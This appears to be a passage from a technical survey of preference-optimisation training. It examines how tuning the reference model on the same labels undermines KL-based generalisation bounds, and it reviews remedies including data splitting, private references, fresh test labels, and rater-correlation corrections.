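This test comes close to isolating the effect of shared data, because both references have the same origin and the same amount of training. However, it measures the quality of the final model's answers, not the effect on a bound. One could measure that effect by comparing each model's error on the pairs used to tune its reference with its error on new pairs. If the advantage on the same half is real, it would be another case in which tuning the reference improves the model and invalidates the bound.

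Liu and colleagues had tried the same idea in 2024, with less success. They trained a Mistral model with DPO on UltraFeedback, which scored 16.24 on AlpacaEval 2, and used it as the reference for training the original supervised model again. They tried five values of $\beta$. The best gave 16.75 and the other four scored below the reference, so the half-point gain may come only from picking the best of five. Using a stronger, separately developed Mistral model as the reference gave 20.25. This suggests that the quality of the reference matters more than whether it was trained on the same labels, though the two references also differ in many other ways.

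In both papers, the best $\beta$ tended to be larger with a tuned reference. It rose from 0.01 to 1.0 for Liu and colleagues, and from 0.005 to 0.2 for one of the Qwen models. A developer who reported only the stronger penalty would seem to be constraining the policy more tightly, even though much of the movement had already happened when the reference was tuned.

### How much of the labels a tuned reference absorbs

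A reference trained on a set of preference pairs can still give the rejected response the higher likelihood in many of them. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) computed the likelihoods of both responses in every UltraFeedback training pair under three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, a supervised model, and a model further trained with SimPO. Preference training moved the likelihoods toward the labels, but even the SimPO model gave the rejected response the higher likelihood in about 45% of the pairs.

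Part of that figure comes from how it was measured. SimPO trains on the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while Yuan and colleagues summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a response, which counts against longer responses. The two responses in an UltraFeedback pair often differ a lot in length.

The 45% error rate also doesn't show that the reference is nearly independent of the labels. If the labels had been coin flips, a model that had never seen them would misrank close to 50% of the 61,000 pairs, and chance would rarely move that by more than half a point. If training on those labels brought the figure down to 45%, and a developer then set both prior and posterior equal to the trained model, Maurer's formula would give an upper bound of 45.9% on a true error of 50%. With so many pairs, a little memorisation is enough to make the bound fail. With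 real labels, the same 45% could come from learning something general about good answers, but the training pairs alone aren't enough to distinguish that from memorisation.

Yuan and colleagues studied a different problem, which arises when the reference favours the rejected response. DPO then gives the pair less weight as the policy becomes less wrong than the reference, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. With $\beta=1$, if the reference favours the rejected response by 3 nats and the policy favours it by 1, the pair's weight is only 0.12. Their remedy, Hybrid-DPO, treats the reference as neutral on such pairs. In a controlled comparison from the same supervised model, it raised the share of held-out pairs that the policy's likelihood ranks correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%.

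The full method also replaces the supervised reference with a model already trained with SimPO. Removing that part lowered the AlpacaEval scores of two Llama 3 models by 4.1 points on average. If the SimPO training used UltraFeedback, as the paper's main experiments do, the setup is the same as Pre-DPO's, and the benefit appears larger. This result also concerns how well the final model answers instructions.

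### Moving the reference during training

Trust-region DPO (Gorbatovski and colleagues) updates the reference in one of two ways while the policy is training, rather than after a first round finishes. A *soft update* sets the reference's weights, after every step, to a weighted average of the policy's weights and the reference's old ones. A *hard update* copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals, such as every 512 steps.

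Gorbatovski and colleagues wanted to reduce over-optimisation, in which a policy gets worse as it moves further from the reference. In DPO this often happens because the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected responses fall during training, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the data. They argue that DPO's loss surface flattens as the policy moves away from a fixed reference, which makes the drift hard to reverse. Resetting the reference restores the curvature. In 100 runs of a toy problem, ordinary DPO raised the probability of sequences outside the data, while the versions with a moving reference lowered it.

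The reference quickly comes to depend on the labels. With a soft update that gives the policy 60% of the weight, the supervised model's weights make up only 1% of the reference after five steps. From then on, the reference is roughly the policy of a few steps earlier. During a single pass through the data, the reference is still independent of each new batch of pairs when training reaches it. By the end of the pass, the reference depends on almost all the pairs, so the final reference can't be the prior for a bound computed on them.

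The divergence from a moving reference is also a poor measure of the total distance, for the same reason as with Pre-DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring every policy's divergence from the original supervised model. They trained Pythia-2.8B with many values of $\beta$ and asked GPT-4 to rate the answers to 150 provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Close to the supervised model, policies trained with fixed and moving references received similar ratings. Further away, the ratings fell sooner with the fixed reference, and the moving reference reached a higher peak. But the supervised model was itself fine-tuned on the preferred responses, so the distance from it omits some of the labels' influence.

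On AlpacaEval 2, DPO's score on a Llama 3 8B base model rose from 18.2% to 27.7% with hard updates and to 27.3% with soft updates. The gain on the instruction-tuned version was about three points. The base model's larger gain is partly due to a weak baseline, which Gorbatovski and colleagues took from earlier work. When Yuan and colleagues ran both methods themselves, ordinary DPO reached 24.3% on the base model and trust-region DPO reached 31.8%. Across their four models the gain was between 1.4 and 7.5 points, so the advantage seems real but varies a lot.

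The direct comparisons on Pythia models were more mixed. GPT-4 judged 500 answers from each method. On the Anthropic dialogues, soft updates at 2.8 billion parameters won 42% of the comparisons with ordinary DPO and lost 32%. At 6.9 billion parameters, they won 35% and lost 41%. On the Reddit summaries, hard updates at 6.9 billion parameters won 49% and lost 41%.

### Repeating the cycle with new labels

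Many developers train in several rounds. In each new round, they sample responses from the latest policy, collect labels for them, fit a new reward model and optimise again. If the latest policy becomes the reference for the next round, the new labels are independent of it because its weights were final before anyone sampled the new responses, but the old labels are not, because they helped train it. Pooling all the labels therefore produces a data set that is only partly independent of the reference.

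If developers instead use the supervised model as the reference in every round, that reference is independent of all the labels. The pooled examples are still not independent draws from one distribution, because the first round's labels shaped the policy that generated the second round's responses. A bound would have to allow for data collected in sequence, as bounds for bandit problems do.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds with a supervised language model of about 410 million parameters and the AlpacaFarm instructions. In each round, a "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human raters, labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on these labels and optimised the policy against it. They then used the gold model to score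 the policy on 2,000 unseen instructions. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

They varied how each round used earlier labels and policies. The reward model could learn from only the latest labels, all labels pooled, or a fixed-size sample of labels from all rounds. The policy could restart from the supervised model, continue from the last policy, or start from a blend of the previous round's initial and final policies. When a run continued from an earlier policy, the KL penalty also measured divergence from that policy.

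Pooling all the labels and restarting from the supervised model did best. The advantage was clearest for policies between 50 and 200 nats from the supervised model. In the first round, policies beyond about 200 nats fell to negative gold scores. After four rounds, all the versions that restarted from the supervised model stayed positive. The gap between the small reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed with each round, though the gains shrank after the third round and some over-optimisation remained.

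When training continued from the last policy, the policy over-optimised in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Its outputs had become so uniform that further training could do little to improve them. Blending improved steadily but didn't catch up with restarting, although it did better with a larger reward model of 160 million parameters.

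The worst arm was also the one in which the reference depended most on the labels. It sampled equally from all rounds, so by the fourth round three-quarters of its training pairs were older pairs that had already shaped the policy it started from. The shared data may not be the cause, though, because the arms differ in other ways. Pooling gave the best arm up to 4,000 labelled pairs, against 1,000 for the others, and more data is known to reduce over-optimisation. Restarting from the supervised model also removes any flaws the policy has acquired, whichever model the penalty uses as its reference.

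The penalty was very weak in these runs. With $\beta=0.0001$, a policy 200 nats from its reference loses only 0.02 points of reward, so the choice of reference can't have mattered much except by setting the starting point. Pan and colleagues separated these effects by restarting from the supervised model while measuring the penalty from the tuned policy, and there the tuned reference helped. Doing the same in the four-round simulation, with a stronger penalty and the same number of labels in every arm, would show whether reusing old labels in the reference is harmful in itself.

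In Wolf and colleagues' design, each round draws new responses to the same 1,000 prompts, but the policy that writes them has already learned from a reward model trained on those prompts. A bound computed on the latest labels could cover new responses to those prompts. To cover new prompts, the developers would have to label response pairs for prompts that no earlier round had used.

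## Applying the remedies to a reference tuned on the same preferences

When developers tune the reference on a set of labels and then optimise the policy against a reward model fitted to the same labels, the labels change the model twice. The KL divergence that the training code reports measures only the second change.

### Two reweightings by the same scores

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, write the penalty strength as $1/\eta$, so that the best policy is the reference reweighted by $e^{\eta r}$. Call the untuned base model $\pi_0$. If the first stage uses the scores $r$ with $\eta=a$, and the second uses the same scores with $\eta=b$, then

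$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\propto\pi_0\,e^{ar},\qquad \pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{br}\propto\pi_0\,e^{(a+b)r}.$$

The exponents add, as in the earlier example of repeated rounds.

Suppose the scores are standard normal under the base model, and $a=b=2$. Reweighting by $e^{sr}$ moves the average score to $s$ and leaves the spread unchanged, so the reference averages 2 and the policy averages 4. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 is half the squared difference of their means, so the policy is 2 nats from its reference but 8 nats from the base model.

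The total is more than the sum of the two stages, which are 2 nats each. The general identity is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_0)+a\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[r]\big),$$

and the last term is another 4 nats here. It appears because the second stage pushes further in a direction the first stage already favoured. If the second stage had used unrelated scores, the term would be zero and the total would be 4.

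If the scores are pure noise, the policy's average overestimate is 4. The square-root formula for independent noise gives an upper limit of 4 with the 8 nats from the base model, but only 2 with the reported 2 nats.

### Measuring from the last model that saw no labels

The simplest remedy is to report the policy's divergence from the last model frozen before any of the labels influenced it. Developers can keep the tuned reference in the training penalty and compute this divergence separately, by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the log ratio of the policy's probability to the frozen model's. In the example, the log ratio has a standard deviation of 4, so 1,000 responses estimate the 8-nat divergence with a standard error of about 0.13. Developers have to keep the frozen weights and a list of every label file used since.

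The figure will be larger and may be harder to interpret. If the last independent model is a raw pretrained one, much of the divergence comes from learning to answer questions at all, which is unrelated to errors in the reward model. It would also be a poor anchor for the training penalty, because it gives very low probability to the kind of answer developers want.

A better reference may take little extra work to train. Developers usually fine-tune the reference on the preferred response in each pair, but *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes it equally on both responses. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses leaves this training loss unchanged, so the reference learns the format and subject matter of the data but nothing about the preference labels.

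This reference still depends on the texts, so a bound computed on the same pairs of responses covers new labels on those pairs, not new prompts. The bound holds because the labels are still independent draws once the texts are fixed, and Maurer's proof works for independent examples even when they don't share one distribution.

An off-the-shelf model isn't guaranteed to be independent either. Jiang and colleagues note that its undisclosed training data may overlap with the public preference sets.

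### Splitting the labels

A developer who wants the reference to learn from preferences can tune it on some of the labels and keep the rest for the reward model and the bound. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) tunes its reference on demonstrations instead and collects preference labels on separate instructions. It also leaves about 10,000 of the original 52,000 instructions unused, and these would serve well as fresh test prompts.

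Before training starts, the developer should assign all pairs from a given prompt either to tuning the reference or to evaluating the bound, and keep that assignment. The bound then covers how often the trained model misranks new pairs like those in the evaluation set.

Splitting the data reduces accuracy as well as the amount of data left for evaluation. For a reward model that is linear in $d$ features, Cho and Sun's upper limit on the policy's shortfall from the best achievable one has a term proportional to $d/n$, where $n$ is the number of labelled pairs, so halving the labels doubles that term. In their simulations with 1,000 pairs and a strong penalty, a method that split the data between a private reward model and a private policy update had a shortfall of 0.059, slightly worse than leaving the reference untouched. A method that used all the pairs to learn a private reward model had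 a shortfall of 0.024. The comparison overstates the effect of splitting, because the first method also added privacy noise a second time.

In Pan and colleagues' experiment with halves of UltraFeedback, a reference tuned on the other half did nearly as well as one tuned on the same half. This suggests that the loss may be small for language models with tens of thousands of labels.

### Tuning the reference privately

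If the reference is trained with differential privacy, the developer can use every label twice and correct the bound with Dziugaite and Roy's private-prior theorem. The correction is only a few nats when $\varepsilon$ is around $1/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 pairs. Published work on language models uses values of $\varepsilon$ 50 to 1,600 times as large.

Jiang and colleagues protect only the labels and treat the prompts and responses as public. These texts alone determine the line along which a pair's DPO gradient lies, and the label affects only how hard the pair pushes along that line and in which direction. Their method, PrivDPO, therefore replaces the strength of the push with a random number whose average is the true strength. At $\varepsilon=0.5$, a pair whose true strength is 0.5 pushes toward the preferred response with strength 2.04 about 62% of the time and away from it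 with the same strength the other 38%.

Cho and Sun protect the whole pair, including the prompt. They freeze the language model, privately train a linear reward model on its internal features, and use the scores to choose among responses sampled from the reference. Since the scores are private, a developer could reweight the reference by them to get a new, private reference.

The table compares these settings with the theorem. The fourth column gives the privacy correction for 10,000 pairs, using the tighter form from *From Privacy to Generalization*. The accuracies are for predicting held-out labels on the Anthropic dialogues, and they are comparable only within a paper because the two papers used different models and scores.

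| Method | Protects | $\varepsilon$ | Nats added | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | Labels | 0.5 | 380 | 59.4% |
| PrivDPO (Jiang and colleagues) | Labels | 1 | 1,386 | 63.6% |
| DPO with DP-SGD (Jiang and colleagues) | Whole pairs | 16 | No 95% guarantee | 55% |
| DPO with DP-SGD (Cho and Sun) | Whole pairs | 0.5–2 | No 95% guarantee | 52% |
| Private linear reward model (Cho and Sun) | Whole pairs | 0.5–2 | No 95% guarantee | 59–60% |

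Ordinary DPO without privacy reached 64.8% in Jiang and colleagues' main comparison, so PrivDPO at $\varepsilon=1$ loses very little.

The entries without a guarantee rely on approximate privacy, which requires a slack of at least $m\delta_0$. A 95% guarantee allows a slack of at most 0.05. Cho and Sun used 32,000 training pairs and $\delta_0=10^{-5}$, so their slack is at least 0.32. Jiang and colleagues set $\delta_0=1/(10n)$ for DP-SGD, so theirs is at least 0.1.

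Lowering $\delta_0$ is mostly a matter of reporting. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a private optimiser for RLHF and DPO whose guarantee holds for any $\delta_0$ above zero, with $\varepsilon$ growing like $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta_0)}$. At that rate, lowering $\delta_0$ enough for Cho and Sun's data would raise $\varepsilon$ by only about 10%.

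The size of $\varepsilon$ is a harder problem. The noise in PrivDPO has a standard deviation of about $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small, so it is about 100 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Even if all 10,000 pairs pushed the same way with strength 0.5, the noise in their average would have a standard deviation of 1, twice the signal, so a reference tuned this privately would have learned almost nothing.

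With the 161,000 Anthropic pairs, $\varepsilon=0.1$ would add a small penalty of about 256 nats, or 0.0016 per pair. Neither paper tested a value this low. The noise variance would be about 25 times its level at $\varepsilon=0.5$, so the developer would need about 25 times as many labels to learn as much.

Cho and Sun's theory suggests that small private reward models have better prospects. The privacy part of their limit is proportional to $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$, which equals the ordinary $d/n$ term when $\varepsilon=1/\sqrt n$. The correction for a private prior is also small at this $\varepsilon$. These rates omit constants and logarithms and apply to a linear layer on frozen features, not to billions of trained weights.

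The theorem may also allow for far more dependence than there is. Jiang and colleagues measured how much better a trained model predicted the labels of its training pairs than those of test pairs, then subtracted the same difference for the base model. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the gap was below one percentage point on all three data sets. For a measured error of 25% on 161,000 pairs, the theorem allows for about 12 points. The small gap is encouraging, but it comes from one simple attack, and a stronger one might find more dependence.

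For a private reference, the developer must record $\varepsilon$, $\delta_0$, the number of passes through the labels, and whether the method protects only the labels or whole pairs. Two passes at $\varepsilon = 0.5$ count as $\varepsilon = 1$. If the method protects only the labels, the bound covers new labels on the same pairs, as it does for the reference tuned on both responses.

### Localized and recursive bounds for repeated rounds

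Catoni's localization has an analogue for responses, which helps when the original base model is no longer available. Suppose each score is a true value plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Reweighting the base model by $e^{a\cdot\text{true value}}$ gives a reference that nobody can build. This reference depends on the true values but not on the labels, so the formula for independent noise applies to it.

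Write $K$ for the reported divergence from the tuned reference and $x$ for the policy's average overestimate. On average over the noise, the policy's divergence from the ideal reference is at most $K+ax$, by the same Jensen step that Catoni uses. Putting this into the formula gives $x\le\sigma\sqrt{2(K+ax)}$, and solving for $x$ gives

$$x\;\le\;a\sigma^2+\sqrt{a^2\sigma^4+2\sigma^2K}.$$

In the example with $a=b=2$ and $K=2$, if the scores are pure noise, the limit on the overestimate is 4.83 and the actual overestimate is 4. If half the variance in the scores is noise, the limit is 2.73 and the actual overestimate is 2. Measuring from the base model gives limits of 4 and 2.83, respectively, so localization gives a tighter limit only when a good part of the variation in scores is real. The uncorrected formula would give 2 and 1.41, both below the actual overestimates.

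To use this bound, the developer must know the strength of every earlier stage and have an estimate of the noise. The derivation also assumes that each stage reached its exact solution on the same scores, which doesn't happen in real training. The bound applies to the part of the overestimate that comes from random errors.

For repeated rounds with new labels, a developer could use the recursive bound of Wu and colleagues, with one step per round. The model from round $t$ may depend on labels from rounds 1 to $t$, and the bound for that step uses the labels from round $t$ onward. With four rounds of 1,000 labels, as in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues, the four steps would use 4,000, 3,000, 2,000 and 1,000 labels. In the last step, the confidence term alone raises a measured rate of 10% to a limit of 14.7%, before any KL divergence is added, and the bound needs three such limits.

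The theorem also assumes independent draws from one distribution, but labels pooled from several rounds don't meet that assumption. Wu and colleagues leave open how the bound performs when data arrives in sequence. A developer could restore the assumption by sampling some pairs in every round from one frozen model and computing the bound only on those. The bound would then cover the error rate on the frozen model's responses, which matter less with each round as the policy moves away from them. The developer must also freeze each round's model before collecting later labels, and record which labels it was trained on.

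### Labelling fresh pairs and testing once

The simple alternative is to finish training, sample new prompts, collect new labels and test the finished model once. The history of the reference then doesn't matter. The developer can also sample responses from the trained policy, which are the ones that matter most, whereas a bound on existing labels covers responses from whichever model wrote the old pairs.

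The table compares the options on one example with 10,000 labelled pairs, of which the trained model misranks 25%. Each of the two training stages moved the weights in the same direction by a distance that corresponds to a KL divergence of 50 nats. The total distance from the untuned model is twice as long, which corresponds to 200 nats. The ranking uses the policy's log ratio to the untuned model, so the tuned reference affects the bound only through the prior.

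| Method | Pairs counted | KL, in nats | Error at most, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior at the tuned reference, no correction | 10,000 | 50 | 29.9%, but not valid |
| Prior at the untuned model | 10,000 | 200 | 34.4% |
| Reference tuned on half the labels | 5,000 | 50 | 31.9% |
| Private reference, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 10,000 | 50 to 200 | 30.0% to 34.5% |
| Private reference, $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 10,000 | 50 | 39.0% |
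| Fresh pairs, tested once | 1,000 | none | 28.4% |

The private reference at $\varepsilon=0.01$ has a range because it would probably have learned little and stayed near the untuned model. The last row assumes that the error on fresh pairs is also 25%. If the model had memorised some of its training labels, the test would measure a higher error on fresh pairs.

A thousand fresh labels give the tightest valid bound in the table. Dubois and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 1,000 simulated labels cost \$6, a fiftieth of the human price, so 1,000 human labels would have cost about \$300. Simulated labels are a poor substitute here because they would certify agreement with the simulator rather than with human raters. For a single finished model, there seems to be little reason to use the other methods. They are more useful when fresh labels are scarce, for example because the raters are medical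 specialists, or when a developer wants a guarantee that covers many candidate models at once.

### Does a shared-data reference make the KL budget misleading?

The case that independence matters starts from how people read the KL figure. A KL budget is supposed to limit how far the policy can exploit mistakes in the reward model. Jiang and colleagues, for example, describe the penalty as keeping the trained model from drifting too far from the base model, but developers have usually already tuned the reference on the preferred responses. Someone who reads the figure this way would take the 2 nats in the example as the policy's whole distance from the base model. The penalty has other purposes, such as keeping responses varied, for which independence doesn't matter.

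The next premise is that a small divergence from the reference limits how much the policy can exploit random errors only if the reference is independent of those errors. The example of the thousand worthless responses shows this for the policy's total error, but not for the change in error from the reference to the policy.

The argument also depends on the tuned reference having absorbed substantial noise from the labels, and the objection about many labels and coarse tuning is strong on this point. Suppose the base model wrote both responses in every pair, and fine-tuning on the preferred ones reproduces their distribution exactly. Since the preferred response is one of only two draws, no response can become more than twice as likely. The policy's divergence from the base model then exceeds the reported divergence from the tuned reference by at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Choosing one of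 20 existing checkpoints by its score on the labels would matter even less.

Real fine-tuning also memorises, though. When Jiang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO, the gap between training and test pairs was 9.8 percentage points on the Anthropic dialogues, 7.4 on the Reddit summaries and 9.6 on UltraFeedback. For 161,000 pairs and a measured error of 25%, Maurer's formula with zero divergence allows a gap of only about half a point. The measured gaps are for the final model, so the reference's share is probably smaller. A reference that is a fully optimised policy, as in Pre-DPO, would have memorised much more.

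Another objection is that the tuned reference may be better. In the example, if half the variance in the scores is real, tuning raises the reference's average true value by 1 and its overestimate by 1, and the second stage does the same. A developer who cares about the quality of the answers should keep the tuned reference. But the reported figure would still be 2 nats when the labels had moved the model by 8, and the developer can keep the tuned reference while reporting the larger number.

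The most important objection is that the reward model's errors may be mostly systematic, such as overrating long answers. Measuring from an independent model corrects only for random errors, so in that case it would fix only a small part of the problem. The evidence on how large the random errors are is indirect. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other (65% against 66%), but could give qualitatively different results on over-optimisation. They got closer to human behaviour by simulating 13 different annotators and flipping a quarter of the labels at random, which suggests that label noise matters for over-optimisation.

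A developer can estimate the random part directly by fitting a second reward model to fresh labels and scoring the same policy's responses with both models. If half the variance is noise, and the first model gives the policy an average score of 4, the second gives it 2. The drop measures the errors that came from the first model's particular labels. It doesn't include errors that both models learned from their raters, because those affect both scores equally.

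## Reference models tuned by the same raters on different examples

A developer can keep every evaluation label out of the reference model's training data and still have the same people supply both. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, an early preference-trained version of GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote the demonstrations used to tune the reference model and ranked the responses used to train the reward model. The two data sets were separate, with about 13,000 and 33,000 training prompts respectively.

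### Panel risk and population risk

Whether a bound survives this arrangement depends on whose choices it is about. Let $L_j(h)$ be the probability that a predictor $h$ gets rater $j$'s choice wrong on a new pair of responses. For a panel of $J$ raters drawn from a population $\mathcal H$, such as all future users, there are two risks to bound:

$$L_{\text{panel}}(h)=\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}L_j(h),\qquad L_{\text{pop}}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{j\sim\mathcal H}\big[L_j(h)\big].$$

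Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They use the term intra-user generalisation for predicting new choices by the people who supplied the training data, and inter-user generalisation for predicting the choices of anyone in the population.

Maurer's bound holds for the panel risk because, with the 40 raters and the finished reference fixed, the new labels are independent and the prior is the same for every sample of new prompts. The raters' tastes shaped the reference and will also shape the new labels. But fixing the raters fixes their tastes, so the reference carries no information about which new pairs will come up or how an undecided rater will choose. Raters with different tastes produce labels with different distributions, but the proof only needs independence.

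This assumes that each rater's preferences don't change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained stress or distressing material could change raters' preferences while they work. This is a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes mainly from content moderation, not preference labelling. If it is right, the bound applies to the panel in the state it was in when it labelled the evaluation pairs.

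The same calculation gives no guarantee about the population risk. A different panel would have produced both different evaluation labels and a different reference, so the prior depends on the evaluation sample through the raters. Suppose every pair contains one formal and one casual response, and half the population always prefers the formal one while the other half always prefers the casual one. A developer hires one rater, who prefers formal responses, and tunes the reference on that rater's demonstrations, so the reference learns to favour formality. The same rater then labels 10,000 new pairs, and the reference predicts every label correctly. With the posterior equal to the prior, Maurer's formula gives an upper bound of 0.08% on the error rate. The bound is correct for this rater, but the error rate across the population is 50%.

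A larger panel reduces the problem but does not remove it. In a panel of 40, the larger camp has about 22.5 members on average, so a reference that matches that camp's taste gets about 43.7% of the panel's choices wrong. With 40,000 new labels from the panel, the formula gives about 44.8%, which is still too low for the population.

### How many labels a panel is worth

Now suppose the reference has no connection with the panel. Labels from one person still resemble each other more than labels from different people, so they carry less information about the population. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*. If each of $J$ raters gives $k$ labels, the effective number of independent labels is

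$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Jk}{1+(k-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between a predictor's errors on two labels from the same rater. For a predictor with an average error of 25%, $\rho=0.05$ means that its error rate varies from rater to rater with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

At that correlation, 40 raters giving 1,000 labels each are worth about 785 independent labels, because 40,000 divided by $1+999\times0.05$ is 785. If 400 raters give 100 labels each, the total is worth about 6,700. The standard error of the measured risk is 1.5 points with 40 raters, compared with 0.2 points if all the labels were independent.

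One rater's labels are equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent labels, however many the rater gives. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of labels needed to reach a given effective number. With $\rho=0.05$, one rater needs 19 labels to match 10 independent ones and 361 to match 19, and no number is enough to match 20. If the 40 InstructGPT contractors shared the 33,000 ranking prompts equally and $\rho$ was 0.05, their work was equivalent to about 780 independent prompts, close to the limit of 800.

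An AI judge counts as one rater. GPT-4 scored all the responses in UltraFeedback, so the dataset's 61,000 pairs would be worth at most 20 labels at this correlation for predicting how other judges would choose. Asking the same model again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected ten ratings per item from each of several models on one benchmark, and the ten were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that even a large panel of different models can be worth only a few independent votes if their errors are correlated.

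The 0.05 figure is only an illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters. They apply the design effect to groups of raters who share a vendor and working conditions. In their example, 1,000 raters give one label each, in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only about as much evidence as 48 independent raters, so counting people can also overstate the evidence.

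### Bounds for labels that depend on each other

The effective number describes the variance of an average. We can't simply substitute it for $m$ in Maurer's bound, whose proof uses the full distribution of the errors. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound for data of this kind. For one predictor fixed in advance and a loss between 0 and 1, the gap between measured risk and population risk is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

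$$\frac{1}{3J}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,J\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{k}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac2\delta.$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one rater's labels, averaged over raters, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the raters' average losses. Extra labels per rater reduce only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term. With 40 raters, a 25% error rate and $\rho=0.05$, the margin is 8.28 points with 1,000 labels per rater and 8.25 points with infinitely many. For a fixed total number of labels, the formula gives the smallest margin when every label comes from a new rater.

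This bound needs the two variances, and a developer who underestimates $V_{\text{between}}$ gets a guarantee that may be false. *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* (2025) criticizes earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for sequential data on the same grounds, because they rely on assumed constants for the strength of the dependence. It estimates the constant from the data for one class of sequences, but nobody can estimate $V_{\text{between}}$ precisely from 40 people.

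Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, avoid the question. They draw a graph in which each example is a point and a line joins any two examples that may depend on each other. They then split the examples into groups with no lines inside them, apply the ordinary argument to each group, and combine the results. When 40 raters give 1,000 labels each, every group contains one label from each rater, so there are 1,000 groups of 40 independent labels. The bound becomes

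$$\mathrm{kl}\big(L_S(Q)\,\|\,L_{\text{pop}}(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{J+1}{\delta}}{J}.$$

The right-hand side depends on the number of raters, 40, but not on the 1,000 labels from each. The theorem holds for any strength of dependence among a rater's labels, so the bound is the same whether those labels are almost unrelated or all identical.

The table uses 40,000 labels, a measured error of 25%, $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.05$. For Ralaivola and colleagues, it assumes a KL divergence of zero.

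| Raters | Labels each | Effective labels | Error at most, Barreto and colleagues | Error at most, Ralaivola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 785 | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| 400 | 100 | 6,723 | 26.8% | 34.8% |
| 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 | 25.6% | 26.1% |

Any real training makes the last column worse, because the KL divergence is now divided by the number of raters. With a KL divergence of 50 nats, the bound is 93% for 40 raters and 52% for 400.

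Neither result applies to a reference model that the same panel tuned, because Barreto and colleagues require a predictor chosen without the panel, and Ralaivola and colleagues require the same of the prior.

### Evidence on rater effects

How much this matters depends on how strongly models pick up the habits of particular people. In an early study, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT on three language-understanding data sets whose examples were written by crowdworkers. Giving the model the identity of each example's writer raised its accuracy by between 1.6 and 4.2 points. The model could also often recognise the most productive writers from their text alone.

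The researchers then tested the model on writers it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions by 84 people, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether the new writers' questions were just harder, they moved a small share of a prolific writer's examples into the training set, and accuracy on the rest rose quickly. The largest data set, with about 400,000 examples by 380 people, showed little sign of the effect.

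Those workers wrote text, as people do when they write demonstrations for a reference model. A comparison label carries much less of a person's style, so we should expect smaller effects in preference data. Ouyang and colleagues found a small effect when they divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the group left out.

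It is unclear how much of this 2.8-point gap is a rater effect. If the higher figure includes pairs that the reward model trained on, part of the gap is ordinary overfitting. But the gap may also understate the rater effect, because the reward models started from the fine-tuned reference. Unless the researchers retrained that reference for every split, the demonstrations written by the held-out group had already influenced it.

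Ouyang and colleagues also hired labellers who had produced no training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did, which is good evidence that the model had not just learned 40 people's quirks. But the new labellers came from the same vendors, so the result is weak evidence about the wider public. Ouyang and colleagues split the training and test data by customer, so no customer's prompts appeared in both. This protects against a model learning one customer's habits, but not against it learning one labeller's.

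More recent work finds large differences between raters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a single rater's preference ratings of text had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement, and averaging about nine raters raised it to 0.74. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) examined a benchmark in which three people judged emotional text from several models. Differences between raters accounted for 22.1% of the total variation in scores, and differences between models accounted for 0.7%. Removing one rater could change which model won. The study estimated that the benchmark would need 27 raters to reach the usual standard of reliability, and that with three raters no number of sentences would be enough, for the same reason that a rater's labels have a ceiling of $1/\rho$.

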